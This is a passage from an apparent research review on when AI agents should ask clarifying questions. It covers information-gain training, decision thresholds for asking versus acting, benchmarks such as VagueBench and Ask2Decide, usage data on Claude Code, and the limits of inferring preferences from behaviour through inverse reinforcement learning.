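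Even so, information gain is useful for training, because it can reward a model for its questions without anyone putting a price on outcomes. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model to watch an agent at work on customer-service tasks and put questions to the customer when something was unclear. Computing the expected gain would have meant averaging over every possible goal and reply. During training, however, the true goal g is known, so Deng and colleagues measured how much more probable the model found the text of that goal after an exchange:

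R = (1/L) [ log P(g | x, Q, A) − log P(g | x) ]

Here x is the conversation so far, Q and A are the question and its answer, and L is the length of the goal's text. The model gets zero reward if it says nothing. The simulated customer had to reveal information only in reply to specific, relevant questions. Otherwise, any vague question would have earned the model a reward.

In one comparison, agents completed 17.8% of tasks with this model's help and 15.4% without it. The tests contained only 115 shopping tasks and 50 airline tasks, so the gain amounts to about two tasks in the first group and one or two in the second. Deng and colleagues rewarded another version for asking questions that a separate language model judged to be good. With that version's help, agents completed 13.2% of tasks, fewer than with no questions.

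A model may also learn to ask good questions in one kind of task but not in others. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) describes models trained to imitate a program whose questions maximise information gain. Earlier work had found that models that only make predictions could transfer what they learned to a new task, but the researchers did not find this kind of transfer when they left one task out of training.

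### Letting the model ask freely

A simpler approach skips the calculation and lets the language model choose the question. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) call this generative active task elicitation (GATE) and compare it with older methods such as prompting and active learning. Someone who writes a prompt can say anything, but the system doesn't respond until they have finished. In active learning, the system uses earlier labels to choose the next example, but the person can only label examples. GATE combines the freedom of a prompt with the adaptation of active learning.

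Li and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to question users in three ways. It could make up an example and ask for a verdict ("Are you interested in the following article?"), ask a yes-or-no question, or ask an open question. In their example of an open question, a news reader has written a prompt that mentions an interest in science and a dislike of finance. When the model asks about hobbies, the reader says that they play tennis and read a lot about it, which they had not thought of when writing the prompt.

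In the experiment, 388 people each spent up to five minutes explaining their preferences by using one of these methods, writing their own prompt, or labelling examples. The topics were news articles, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and what a valid email address looks like. Everyone then judged new cases, and GPT-4 predicted their judgements from their earlier responses. Open questions led to better predictions than people's own prompts did on news articles and email addresses, and to about equally good ones on stealing bread. People generally found answering less mentally demanding than writing a prompt, especially when they only had to label an example or say yes or no.

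This is good evidence from real people that questions can bring out things a prompt misses. However, each combination of method and topic had only 20 to 30 participants, and predicting which articles somebody likes is very different from booking their holiday. The method also does nothing to steer the model towards the most valuable question, and Li and colleagues mention this lack of explicit optimisation as a limitation. When they let GPT-4 ask any type of question in early trials, it repeated itself or lost track of the task. Current models would presumably hold a better conversation, but they could still spend five minutes on a less valuable topic, such as gardens.

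### Learning from conversations that went well

Language models often guess what a user wants when they should ask. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that ordinary training causes this. Developers commonly train chatbots on the judgements of people who compare two possible next replies. A complete answer looks better than a question, even if the answer rests on a guess, because the person comparing them doesn't see how the conversation would have continued after the question.

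Zhang and colleagues therefore score a question by the final answers it leads to. For example, a user might ask about "football", which means different sports to different people. Several simulated users, each with their own reading of the request, answer the model's question. The model then gives each of them a final answer, and the question's score depends on how many of these answers are right. If asking and answering directly do equally well, they prefer the direct answer, so that the model doesn't learn to ask unnecessary questions.

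They tested this on short factual questions using F1, which combines the share of expected answers a model finds with the share of its own answers that are correct. With Llama 3, answering directly scored 24.8 out of 100. A model that had learned to ask from examples scored 31.5, and further training on ordinary next-reply judgements left it at 30.9. Training on the later outcome raised it to 36.5. The method resembles the value-of-information formula because it rates a question by the answers it makes possible, but it covers only one question per conversation.

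*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken et al., 2024) extends the idea to conversations of up to three questions on everyday requests, such as how to prepare for a job interview. It uses three language models. The Questioner receives the request and asks questions. The Roleplayer answers them as an invented person, whose description the Questioner can't see. The Oracle sees that description and writes a model answer tailored to the person. The Questioner holds ten conversations for each pairing of a request and a person. From each set of ten, Andukuri and colleagues keep the conversation that makes the Oracle's answer most probable. They train the Questioner on the conversations they kept, then repeat the process with the improved model.

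After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's final answers to the original model's on 72% of tasks. When Andukuri and colleagues trained the model on the questions alone, it lost the ability to answer and kept asking questions. When they trained it to reproduce the Oracle's answers, it started making up facts about the user, because those answers contain details that never came up in the conversation. When a different model played the user, the preference rate fell to 65% with one replacement and peaked at 62% with another.

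Another problem is what the Oracle counts as a good answer. One character, Zara, is an astrophysicist who exchanges mysterious letters with a stranger. The Oracle's advice for her job interview compares unexpected questions to "the enigmatic letters you've been receiving". A Questioner that learns from such targets is rewarded for finding out about the letters, even though no applicant needs that to prepare for an interview, so the reward itself encourages the garden problem.

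### Hiding details and rewarding their recovery

M R and colleagues, whose measure of utility adds up the details an outcome gets right, turned that measure into a training method in October 2026. They start from complete descriptions of photographs and remove parts of them, so the training program knows exactly what is missing. The method works like this:

1. A language model splits a full description into separate details, at least 20 of them. Each gets a weight for its importance and a yes-or-no check, such as "Is the background a blue sky?"
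2. The program hides between 1 and 15 of the details, choosing important ones more often.
3. A language model rewrites the remaining details as a short, natural request.
4. The assistant reads only this request. It questions a simulated user who has the full description but reveals only what the assistant asks about. In training, it gets one question for each hidden detail, without knowing how many there are.
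5. The assistant writes its own full description, and another model runs the checks for the hidden details. The reward is the share that the assistant recovered.
6. The assistant has 32 separate conversations about the same request. Training makes what it did in the better-than-average ones more likely and what it did in the others less likely.

One of these requests describes a yellow, diamond-shaped caution sign on a dark pole, with two birds on a light pole nearby. It leaves out eight details, including the black horse and buggy on the sign, the sign's weathered condition, and a tree in the scene. The horse and buggy have an importance of 0.9 and the tree 0.5, so a good assistant would ask what is on the sign before asking whether there are any trees.

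Adding up each question's contribution to the expected result cancels the intermediate steps and leaves the final result minus what the assistant could have achieved by guessing at the start. That starting point doesn't depend on the questions, so an assistant that maximises the final reward also maximises the total value of the information it gathers, provided it uses the answers well. Rewarding the final result also avoids the island problem, because a question that is useful only in combination with a later one still gets credit when the conversation ends. The assistant never has to calculate a question's value during the conversation.

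M R and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 290 descriptions and tested it on 78 others. With one question per hidden detail and a simulated user who answered all of them, the untrained model recovered 27.7% of the hidden details and the trained model 78.2%. Without questions, they recovered 14.8% and 13.6%, so training had not made the model better at guessing. Asking questions added about 13 percentage points for the untrained model and about 65 for the trained one.

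To check whether the trained model was exploiting a talkative simulated user, the researchers examined 667 of the answers it received. The simulated user had volunteered only 1% of the hidden details in those answers. The model had asked specifically for 18% and drawn out the other 81% by naming a topic, for example by asking what the background should include. Of the answers, 31% contained two or more hidden details. Asking about topics is a reasonable way to interview somebody, and it is also what one would expect from training that limits the number of questions but not their length.

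*IntentRL* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to agents that spend half an hour reading the web before they write a report. The agent must ask about missing items, which are constraints removed from a detailed query and requirements that appear only in the report's grading criteria. The method arranges these in a graph so that the agent asks a question only after getting the answers it depends on. For example, whether the family needs a parking space depends on whether they will drive. The reward depends on how closely a question resembles one of the missing items, with penalties for repetition and irrelevance. This measures a question's value less directly than the share of details recovered does, and the grading criteria may reflect what an examiner wants more than what a reader wants. In the experiments, clarification helped more when the research agent was more capable,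 so good questions may remain useful as agents improve.

### Results with people

M R and colleagues also tested their assistant on 76 people over 456 rounds. In each round, the participant saw a photograph, wrote a prompt for an image generator, and answered up to 15 questions from the assistant, stopping whenever they liked. The generator then produced a single image. Each participant did three rounds with the trained model and three with the untrained one, in random order, and could earn a bonus if the image was close to the photograph.

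People answered an average of 2.81 questions per round with the trained assistant and 4.90 with the untrained one, and the trained assistant's results came closer to the target. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, questioning raised the image's score by 0.0160 with the trained assistant and 0.0085 with the untrained one. The written description's score rose by 0.0350 and 0.0177, respectively. The trained assistant's advantage was clear in rounds with three to five answers and absent in rounds with one or none, so it seems to come from the conversation.

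These are small changes on an abstract scale, and M R and colleagues acknowledge that a higher score does not necessarily mean a more satisfied user. The trained assistant asked fewer questions, but its questions were about 21 words longer and people's answers about 17 words longer, so an average round contained 267 words of dialogue instead of 195. Rounds were still quicker on average, at 440 seconds instead of 534. People may find one broad question easier than several narrow ones, but the study did not measure perceived effort.

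A more serious limitation is that participants had a fixed image to match, so they could look at it whenever the assistant asked something, and a correct answer always existed. A family planning its week has no such reference and may not have decided what its ideal week looks like. The task also made every visible detail part of the goal, whereas a real user who wanted a picture of a caution sign might not care how far apart the birds sit. Finally, the study compared the trained model only with its untrained version, so it doesn't show how either compares with a much larger model that asks good questions without special training.

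In the human study, participants decided when to stop. M R and colleagues also ran simulations in which the trained models decided, and could ask up to twice as many questions as there were hidden details. The models stopped too early. Depending on the model and the simulated user, they got 0.45 to 4.78 fewer answers than when they had to ask one question per hidden detail, and the share of details they recovered was 7.2 to 13.3 percentage points lower. Training with impatient simulated users, who might quit at any moment, did not clearly teach the model to ask its most valuable questions first. When tested with impatient users and allowed one question per detail, the model trained on impatient users recovered 65.9% of the details, while the one trained on patient users recovered 69.1%. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar drop when their Llama 3 model could choose between asking a question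 and answering immediately. It scored 29.1, compared with 36.5 for the version that always asked.

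## Deciding whether to ask or go ahead

Even an agent's best question may not be worth asking, because it takes up the person's time, the agent may already be fairly sure of the answer, and some wrong guesses are easy to correct. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz worked out how a program can weigh these factors, and his reasoning applies to AI agents with few changes.

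### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Horvitz's test case was LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's email and calendar program Outlook. Whenever the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to schedule something, using patterns learned from about 1,000 earlier messages. It then either opened the calendar and filled in an appointment, asked whether the user wanted help, or did nothing.

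To choose, the program compares the expected utilities of the three options, which depend on p, the probability that the user wants the service.

Suppose the family has its house by the sea, and one of the four mentions in an email that a boat trip might be fun. An agent that reads the email could book a trip, ask about it or leave the remark alone. The utilities here are invented, on Horvitz's scale from 0 to 1:

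| | They want the trip | They don't |
|---|---|---|
| Book it | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1 |

Asking beats doing nothing when 0.9p + 0.8(1 − p) > 0.4p + (1 − p), which means the probability p is above 29%. Booking beats asking when p > 0.9p + 0.8(1 − p), which means p is above 89%. The agent should therefore ignore the remark when p is below 29%, ask when it is between 29% and 89%, and book the trip when it is above 89%.

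These thresholds depend on the circumstances. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the program should require a higher probability before it acts. When the user is in a hurry, failing to help does more harm, so the program should act at a lower probability. LookOut also let users set the two thresholds. It waited longer before offering help with long emails, because the users Horvitz observed spent more time reading them before turning to the calendar.

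Another of Horvitz's principles is to do less, but do it correctly, when the goal is uncertain. If LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it showed the relevant week and left the rest to the user. An AI agent booking a holiday could similarly put a free hold on a house instead of paying for it.

Horvitz describes a design and some studies of timing but doesn't test whether the thresholds left people better off. LookOut's problem was also unusually simple, because it offered only one service, which people either wanted or didn't.

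### When a question is worth its cost

The family that asked for a week by the sea expects a booking, so doing nothing is no longer a serious option. The agent can book the quiet cottage, book the lively resort, or ask first. With the utilities from the earlier example, and p as the probability that the family wants quiet, the three options are worth

- cottage: 10p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 8p
- resort: 3p + 9(1 − p) = 9 − 6p
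- asking, then booking the right one: 10p + 9(1 − p) − 0.5 = 8.5 + p

The 0.5 is the penalty for asking the question, in the same units. Asking beats the resort when 8.5 + p is greater than 9 − 6p, which happens when p is above 0.5/7, or about 7%. It beats the cottage when 8.5 + p is greater than 2 + 8p, which happens when p is below 6.5/7, or about 93%. The agent should therefore ask when p is between about 7% and 93%, and otherwise go ahead, even though it will sometimes be wrong.

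The 7 in both fractions is what the family loses if the agent books the wrong place. If L is that loss and c is the cost of the question, asking is worthwhile when p is between c/L and 1 − c/L. If neither place gives refunds, L rises from 7 to 17 and the range widens to between 3% and 97%. If only the cottage refuses refunds, only the upper limit moves, because the agent has to be surer of "quiet" before booking the cottage but no surer than before to book the resort. With free cancellation and an agent that can rebook in a minute, L may be only 1. The range then disappears, because even when both answers are equally likely, guessing has an expected loss of 0.5, which is no more than c.

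This is why an agent can search for houses based on a guess about what the user wants, but shouldn't pay a deposit based on that guess. Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues likewise say in *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* that agents and users should clear up misconceptions before anything irreversible happens.

An unreliable answer narrows the range of probabilities in which asking is worthwhile. If the person who speaks for the four is wrong one time in five, the agent still expects to lose 0.2 × 7 = 1.4 after asking. The question is then worth asking only if the expected loss without it is above 1.9, which requires a probability of "quiet" between 27% and 73%. If the agent is already 80% sure, asking this person doesn't reduce its expected loss.

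Real agents also have options between stopping to ask and going ahead without asking. *AgentHabit* (2026), a scheme for classifying how agents behave on everyday tasks, separates agents that ask and wait from agents that ask and keep working while they wait. Looking up trains while the family considers the question about noise reduces the delay, as long as the answer doesn't make the search useless. An agent can also go ahead without asking and flag its assumptions for the user to check afterwards.

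### Doubt about the request and doubt about the task

The thresholds assume that the agent knows p. A language model has no ready-made figure for how likely a family is to want quiet, so the agent has to estimate one. There are several ways to do this:

- It can use the probabilities that the model assigns to each word as it writes. Many companies that sell access to their models don't reveal these.
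- It can run the model several times and count. If six of ten runs read the request as a wish for quiet, the estimate is 60%, but the agent has paid for ten runs.
- Developers can train a separate program to predict mistakes, which requires records of past runs that somebody has marked as right or wrong.
- The agent can simply ask the model to state how sure it is. This is cheap and works with any model, but models tend to overstate their confidence.

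*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) argues that only the last option is practical for most agents built on commercial models, and that asking for a single confidence number is a mistake. An agent looking for "a shirt" may report low confidence because the shop has hundreds of similar shirts, or because it doesn't know the size. More searching may help it choose among the shirts, but only the user knows the size. A single number can also completely hide uncertainty about what the user wants, as when an agent is 99% sure it can book a resort but has no idea whether the family wants one.

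Matsnev therefore has the model write down two numbers at every step. Action confidence is how likely the next action is to bring the task closer to completion, given the agent's current understanding of the task. Request uncertainty is 0 if the request specifies everything relevant, 0.5 if it leaves open at least one choice the user probably has a preference about, and 1 if critical details are missing. The model must rate request uncertainty before it picks an action, and must ask for clarification if the rating is 0.5 or higher.

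Matsnev tested this on simulated shopping and household tasks, making half of them vague, for example by deleting a product's colour or changing an instruction to "put a mug somewhere". Five models tried each set with the two numbers and with a single confidence score. Matsnev measured performance with F1, which here combines the share of vague requests that the agent asked about with the share of its questions that concerned vague requests. Using the two numbers instead of the single score raised the average F1 across models from 0.18 to 0.46 on shopping tasks and from 0.39 to 0.68 on household tasks.

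These gains are large, but the starting scores were low. An agent that asked about every request would score 0.67, since it would catch all the vague ones and be right half the time. The separated version scores barely above that on household tasks and well below it on shopping. GPT-5.1 did especially badly on shopping, where it asked about only 10.5% of the vague requests, and most of the requests it did ask about were complete. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.25 made little difference on average. Raising it to 0.75 made most models miss far more vague requests, although one model did best at that setting.

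However, average task success across these tests and three ordinary ones fell from 28.6% with a single score to 27.0% with two, though a drop this small could partly be noise. In the failed runs that Matsnev inspected, the model often reasoned at length about whether the request was vague and then only briefly about the action.

Overconfidence is harder to fix. Matsnev found that stated confidence exceeded the actual success rate for every method on every set of tasks. An agent that relies on such figures will skip some questions it should ask. Matsnev suggests training models to tell the two kinds of doubt apart instead of relying on prompt instructions.

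### How rarely chat models ask

Qian and colleagues had already tried training models for this in 2024. Their paper, *Tell Me More!*, introduced IN3 (Intention-in-Interaction), a collection of agent tasks that tests whether a model notices vagueness and asks about the missing details. They treated deciding whether to ask as a separate skill and used IN3 to train a model that questioned the user first and then passed a clearer goal to an agent.

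Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, built a larger test, VagueBench, from real messages to a commercial assistant. They filtered about 100,000 messages down to 4,930 that were complete enough to stand alone, and listed the goal and details in each. Then they removed some of that information to make two vaguer versions of each message. For example, one version of "Help me summarize this article into five bullet points focusing on the economic implications" keeps the details but drops the goal of summarizing, and asks the assistant to "work on" the article instead. The vaguest version is just "Help me work on this article". A simulated user has the complete message and reveals a detail only when the model asks about it.

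Seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked a question on 0.8% to 8.8% of the messages with an unclear goal and on 1.2% to 10.8% of the vaguest ones. Larger models were not consistently better. When instructed to ask when necessary, Qwen3.5-27B, one of the seven, asked on 38.4% of the messages with an unclear goal and 47.2% of the vaguest ones, but also on 42.8% of the complete messages. The instruction made the model ask more often, but it did not make the model much better at judging when a question was necessary.

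Zhang, Bao and colleagues got better results from a training method called DialogGRPO. For each training message, a strong model that can see the missing details proposes several questions, a simulated user answers them, and the process repeats from each new point in the conversation. This produces a map of possible conversations. The method scores each question on the details it reveals immediately and on how well the conversations that follow it turn out. The trained model learns to prefer questions that score better than the alternatives at the same point. Because the map is built before training starts, training doesn't require running the simulated user again, which saves computation.

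After this training, Qwen3.5-27B asked questions about 88.4% of the messages with an unclear goal and 91.2% of the vaguest ones, but only 5.2% of the complete ones. Its answers also covered more of what the user wanted, and the F1 score for coverage on the vaguest messages rose from 0.38 to 0.67. The researchers expect these gains to be an upper bound because their simulated user always cooperates and never changes its mind.

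It's less clear how often the untrained models were wrong not to ask. VagueBench counts a question as correct for every shortened message, however little a wrong guess would matter. Someone who types "Palo Alto Japanese food" and gets a list of restaurants can add "with a private room" in a few seconds, so by Horvitz's reasoning it may be sensible to answer straight away. Two human judges thought that at least 96% of a sample of the shortened messages needed a question, but they could see the complete versions, which probably made the gaps seem more serious. Still, a model that answers "Help me work on this article" without asking anything has to guess what kind of help the user wants. Only 1.5% of the messages asked the assistant to carry out a task, so VagueBench provides little evidence about agents, whose mistakes tend to do more harm.

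### Ask2Decide

In tests of agents, a lucky guess can look like good judgement. Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues point out in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* that a coding agent that guesses a missing requirement correctly usually gets the same score as one that asked about it. Other tests check only whether the agent can pick the right question. In part of *QuestBench* (2025), for instance, a model reads a planning puzzle with a fact missing and chooses from a list of questions, so the test doesn't show how the model would have used the answer.

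*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) deals with both problems in Ask2Decide, a set of 43 planning tasks such as routing vans, assigning nurses and scheduling crews. The agent receives a short request and a set of records. Some facts are missing from the records or out of date, and only an "operator", played by a person or a language model, can supply them. The agent can question the operator, who sends at most 15 messages, and it can run optimisation software to work out a plan. It is told that its first plan will count. If the operator rejects that plan, the agent may revise it twice, but the revisions are scored separately.

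Since these are mathematical planning problems, a program can calculate exactly how good each plan is. An unworkable plan has a loss of 1. Otherwise, the loss is the fraction by which the plan falls short of the best possible one. The program can also calculate what each hidden fact is worth:

Δ = min over plans x of max { loss of x without the fact, loss of x with the fact }

The agent doesn't know whether the fact holds, so it picks the plan with the smallest worst-case loss, Δ. If Δ is 0, one plan is best whether or not the fact holds, so the question is useless. Unlike the value of information, Δ can be calculated without probabilities, because it depends only on the worst case.

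In a task about blending sweets, the true price of maltose changes the best recipe, while the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from 3,250 to 2,800 dollars without changing the recipe. Many of the useful facts have a "twin", a similar fact about something else that leaves the best plan unchanged. In a task with two shared vans, learning that one van must be back by 10:00 instead of 11:40 changes the best plan, but a similar deadline for the other van does not. An agent that asks about everything will learn both deadlines, while one that thinks about its plan should ask mainly about the one that affects it.

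The value of a fact can depend on what else the agent knows. In the van task, the first deadline has a Δ of 0.353 for an agent that has only the records, but 0.007 for one that knows all the other hidden facts. Between the same two agents, the Δ of a 25-minute limit on each ride rises from 0 to 0.141.

Tang, Fan and colleagues ran four models on all 43 tasks:

| Model | Questions per task | Unworkable first plans | Loss with facts missing | Loss with all facts given | Useful facts learned | Twins learned |
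|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 | 3% | 0% |

When the models had every fact from the start, only 5% to 28% of their plans were unworkable, so they could mostly solve the problems but failed to find out what they were. The three models that asked regularly learned 39% to 52% of the useful facts and 32% to 41% of the twins, so their questions favored useful facts only weakly, if at all. There were so few tasks that each model's margins of error for the two shares overlap. The preference for useful facts disappeared on 17 of the larger tasks, where GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task and learned 37% of the useful facts and 39% of the twins.

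Rejections helped a good deal. GLM-5.3 Flash had asked almost nothing, but after up to two revisions its loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62. The other three started far apart and ended between 0.42 and 0.45. An agent can therefore make up for poor questions by trial and error, as long as somebody inspects the plan before it takes effect, for example before the agent pays a family's non-refundable deposit.

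The test probably makes the models look worse because the operator answers only questions about specific things, so "any other constraints?" yields no information. Tang, Fan and colleagues did this to stop agents from collecting every fact at once, but a real dispatcher would probably respond by mentioning the van that has to be back early. Broad questions worked well in the image experiments by M R and colleagues, where most of the recovered details came from questions that merely named a topic. Nearly all the hidden facts in Ask2Decide concern quantities, rules and availability, and only 9% change what the plan should aim for. Ask2Decide therefore provides good evidence about facts that people forget to mention, but little about tastes.

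### People who reject a plan without saying why

Most results on clarifying questions depend on simulated users, which make it easy to repeat a test thousands of times. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025) observe in *ClarifyMT-Bench* that existing tests mostly assume either a single exchange or a cooperative user. In Ask2Decide, 19 people also played the operator, in 79 sessions on 22 of the tasks, which provides a rare check on this assumption.

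People and a language model playing the operator differed most after the agent had proposed a wrong plan. In 43% of their replies at that point, people rejected the plan or hinted at a problem without stating the fact needed to correct it. The model, given ordinary instructions for the role, left the fact out only 7% of the time. People also wrote shorter replies, averaging 24 characters against the model's 35, excluding spaces and punctuation.

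An agent that practises on the simulated operator gets used to being told exactly what went wrong. A person is more likely to write "no, that doesn't work", leaving the agent to find the reason. In these sessions, agents produced more unworkable first plans with the simulated operator than with people (48.5% versus 32.9%), but slightly fewer unworkable final plans (6.1% versus 7.6%).

Tang, Fan and colleagues used the sessions to build a more realistic operator called CalOp. Before each reply, the program randomly picks a type of behaviour, such as correcting a plan or just rejecting it, at the rates observed in people. One call to a language model then selects the facts to reveal, and another writes the reply in the style and length of real ones. CalOp left out the correcting fact in 48% of its replies to wrong plans, close to the 43% observed in people. On an overall measure of reply style,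 it was about half as far from people as the ordinary simulator was. The four models faced CalOp in the main test.

The researchers ran one model on 24 tasks with both simulators. With CalOp, slightly more first plans were unworkable (16 instead of 14), but more final plans were the best possible (20 instead of 17). So a more human simulator doesn't simply make the test harder. When the agent had all the facts, only one or two first plans failed with either simulator, so the main finding doesn't depend on which one they used.

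The 43% figure may not carry over to other settings. The participants were not experts in scheduling nurses or vans, and they read the facts from notes. They were also told to answer only specific questions, which may have made them volunteer less. Someone planning their own holiday has more reason to explain, but has no notes to consult and may not know why a plan feels wrong.

### How often Claude Code stops to ask

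Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows what happens outside such tests. In February, the company published an analysis of how people use Claude Code, based in part on 500,000 sessions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones. It also asked more often than people interrupted it. (Some summaries attach the "twice" to this second comparison, but the main text uses it for complex and simple tasks.)

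Claude Code users with around 10 sessions of experience interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, a turn being one stretch of work between the agent's start and its next stop. More experienced users did so in about 9%. The share of sessions in which the agent could carry out every action without approval also rose, from about 20% among newer users to over 40% among those with 750 sessions. A new user who approves each step has little need to interrupt, while an experienced one lets the agent work and steps in when something looks wrong.

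Anthropic also had Claude sort the reasons for these stops. When the agent stopped by itself, the most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%). Only 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, 12% were to ask for passwords or access, and 11% were to get approval before acting. When users interrupted the agent, 32% of the interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections. A well-timed question might have prevented some of these, but we can't tell how many from these figures.

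Asking more questions on harder tasks is consistent with Horvitz's thresholds, since harder tasks involve more uncertainty. But Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features may affect how often it asks. The company trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, so other agents may behave differently. The data come from late 2025 and early 2026, and almost all the sessions were about software, where users can often run the result to see if it works.

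Anthropic separately examined almost a million tool calls by agents that other companies had built on its models. Claude estimated that only 0.8% of these actions were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If that estimate is roughly right, irreversibility would rarely be a reason for an agent to stop and ask. But nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, and rare actions can still cause most of the harm.

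## Why behaviour alone does not reveal what a person wants

Even a well-chosen question takes up the family's time, but an agent can also learn about them from their behaviour. It may see their bookings from earlier summers, the house listings they looked at last week and the ones they closed after two seconds. Inverse reinforcement learning is the main method for using such records to infer what people want.

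### From choices to a reward

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer chooses a reward, a number that rises when a program does well, and the program learns by trial and error to collect as much of it as possible. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program observes what a person does and looks for a reward that would make those actions sensible. This reward is a utility that the person gains at each step.

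A program could also copy what people do, but Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that finding the reward first lets it plan for situations the records don't cover. For example, if a family has only ever been to Brittany, its bookings still give some idea of how many hours it will drive for a better beach, and the same preference may apply to a trip to Portugal.

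In a common version of the method, the reward is a weighted sum of features such as price, noise and hours on the road. The program guesses the weights, works out which trips someone with those weights would take, and compares them with the real ones. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people travel, gives the rule for improving the guess. Each weight changes in proportion to the feature's total in the real trips minus its expected total in the predicted ones. If the family's real trips average three hours and the predicted ones five, the weight on hours goes down, so long trips count as worse. The program repeats this until the predicted totals match the real ones.

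The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. It used 110 million trips to learn how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%. Route choice suits the method well because people make the same kind of decision repeatedly, whereas the family books only one summer holiday a year.

A record of choices also doesn't show which options were unavailable to the person. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* warns that when a model omits something relevant, the reward it learns can include people's beliefs and constraints as well as their preferences. If the family has camped for five summers because hotels wouldn't take the dog, an agent that doesn't know about the dog will conclude that they prefer camping.

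### What an 88% preference leaves open

People don't choose the same way every time, so the program needs a model of inconsistent choice. One of the most common is Boltzmann rationality, which *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) states in its general form. For a choice between two options it becomes

P(A) = exp(β U(A)) / [exp(β U(A)) + exp(β U(B))]

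U is the utility of each option, and β measures how consistently the person picks the better one. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows, the probability that they choose the worse option approaches zero.

Suppose one of the four picks a quiet house (A) over a lively one (B) in 88% of comparisons. Rearranging the formula gives

β × [U(A) − U(B)] = ln(0.88 / 0.12) ≈ 2

The choices determine only this product. One person may have a weak preference, with a utility difference of 0.5, and follow it reliably (β = 4). Another may have a strong preference, with a difference of 4, and follow it erratically (β = 0.5). Both pick the quiet house 88% of the time, and no number of further comparisons of the same two houses would tell them apart. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes the same ambiguity in competitive games, where a highly rational player with little at stake looks like an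 irrational one with a lot at stake.

The agent learns which house the person prefers, and this may be enough if it only has to book for that person. But it needs to know how strong the preference is to decide whether a question is worth asking. In the earlier example, the wrong booking reduced the family's utility by 7 units and a question reduced it by 0.5. If the wrong booking reduced it by only 0.7, asking would never be worthwhile. The agent also needs to know how strong the preferences are when two of the four disagree, since it can't tell from their clicks who would mind more about losing.

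Prices help a little. If the same person also chooses between cheap and expensive houses, the agent can express the wish for quiet in euros, because β cancels out of the ratio between the weights on quiet and price. This works only if β is the same in both kinds of choice. Someone who studies houses carefully in the evening but picks trains in a hurry at lunch will seem to care less about trains than they do.

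The formula also assumes that mistakes are random and average out over many choices, but many human errors are systematic. A person who always clicks on the first search result, whatever it is, makes the same mistake every time, and the program counts each click as more evidence that they like whatever the website puts on top.

### A planner and a reward

In inverse reinforcement learning, both what a person wants and how they turn that into action are unknown. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) shows how poorly behaviour separates the two.

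They describe a person with three objects. The policy π is everything the person would do in every situation. The reward R says how good each action is for them in each situation. The planner p turns a reward into a policy and contains all of the person's rationality, biases and bad habits. A planner and a reward explain the person's behaviour if

p(R) = π

Consider someone who declines cake whenever a host offers it. At least four pairs fit:

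| What they want | How they choose | How to help them |
|---|---|---|
| To avoid cake | They pick what they want most. | Stop offering. |
| To eat cake | They pick what they want least. | Put a slice on their plate. |
| Nothing in particular | They decline out of habit, whatever they want. | It makes no difference. |
| To eat cake without seeming greedy | They overestimate how much the host would mind. | Tell them there is plenty. |

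All four descriptions predict the same behaviour at every party, but what someone should do to help depends on which one is true. The second person is absurd, but the record of declined cake does not rule them out.

The first theorem generalises this. For any policy π and any reward, some planner produces π from that reward. One such planner ignores the reward and always produces π, so the behaviour is the same whether the person loves cake or hates it. An agent that knows only the behaviour therefore cannot rule out a serious mistake. Whatever it does on the person's behalf, there is some reward under which the harm is at least half the worst possible.

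Researchers already knew that behaviour does not fully determine a reward. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives three reasons. A reward that is the same for every action makes all behaviour optimal, multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change which behaviour is optimal, and the situations observed so far may not distinguish between two candidate rewards. More observation can resolve the third if the person always acts optimally, but it can't resolve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because they assume the agent already knows the whole policy.

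### Why the simplest explanation doesn't settle it

Scientists also face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. A person who wants to avoid cake and does so sounds simpler than one who wants it and thwarts themselves. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this preference for simplicity won't rescue the method. Their argument goes as follows:

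1. Measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that writes them both out.
2. Anyone who has such a pair can get the policy by running the planner on the reward, which takes very little extra code. So no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
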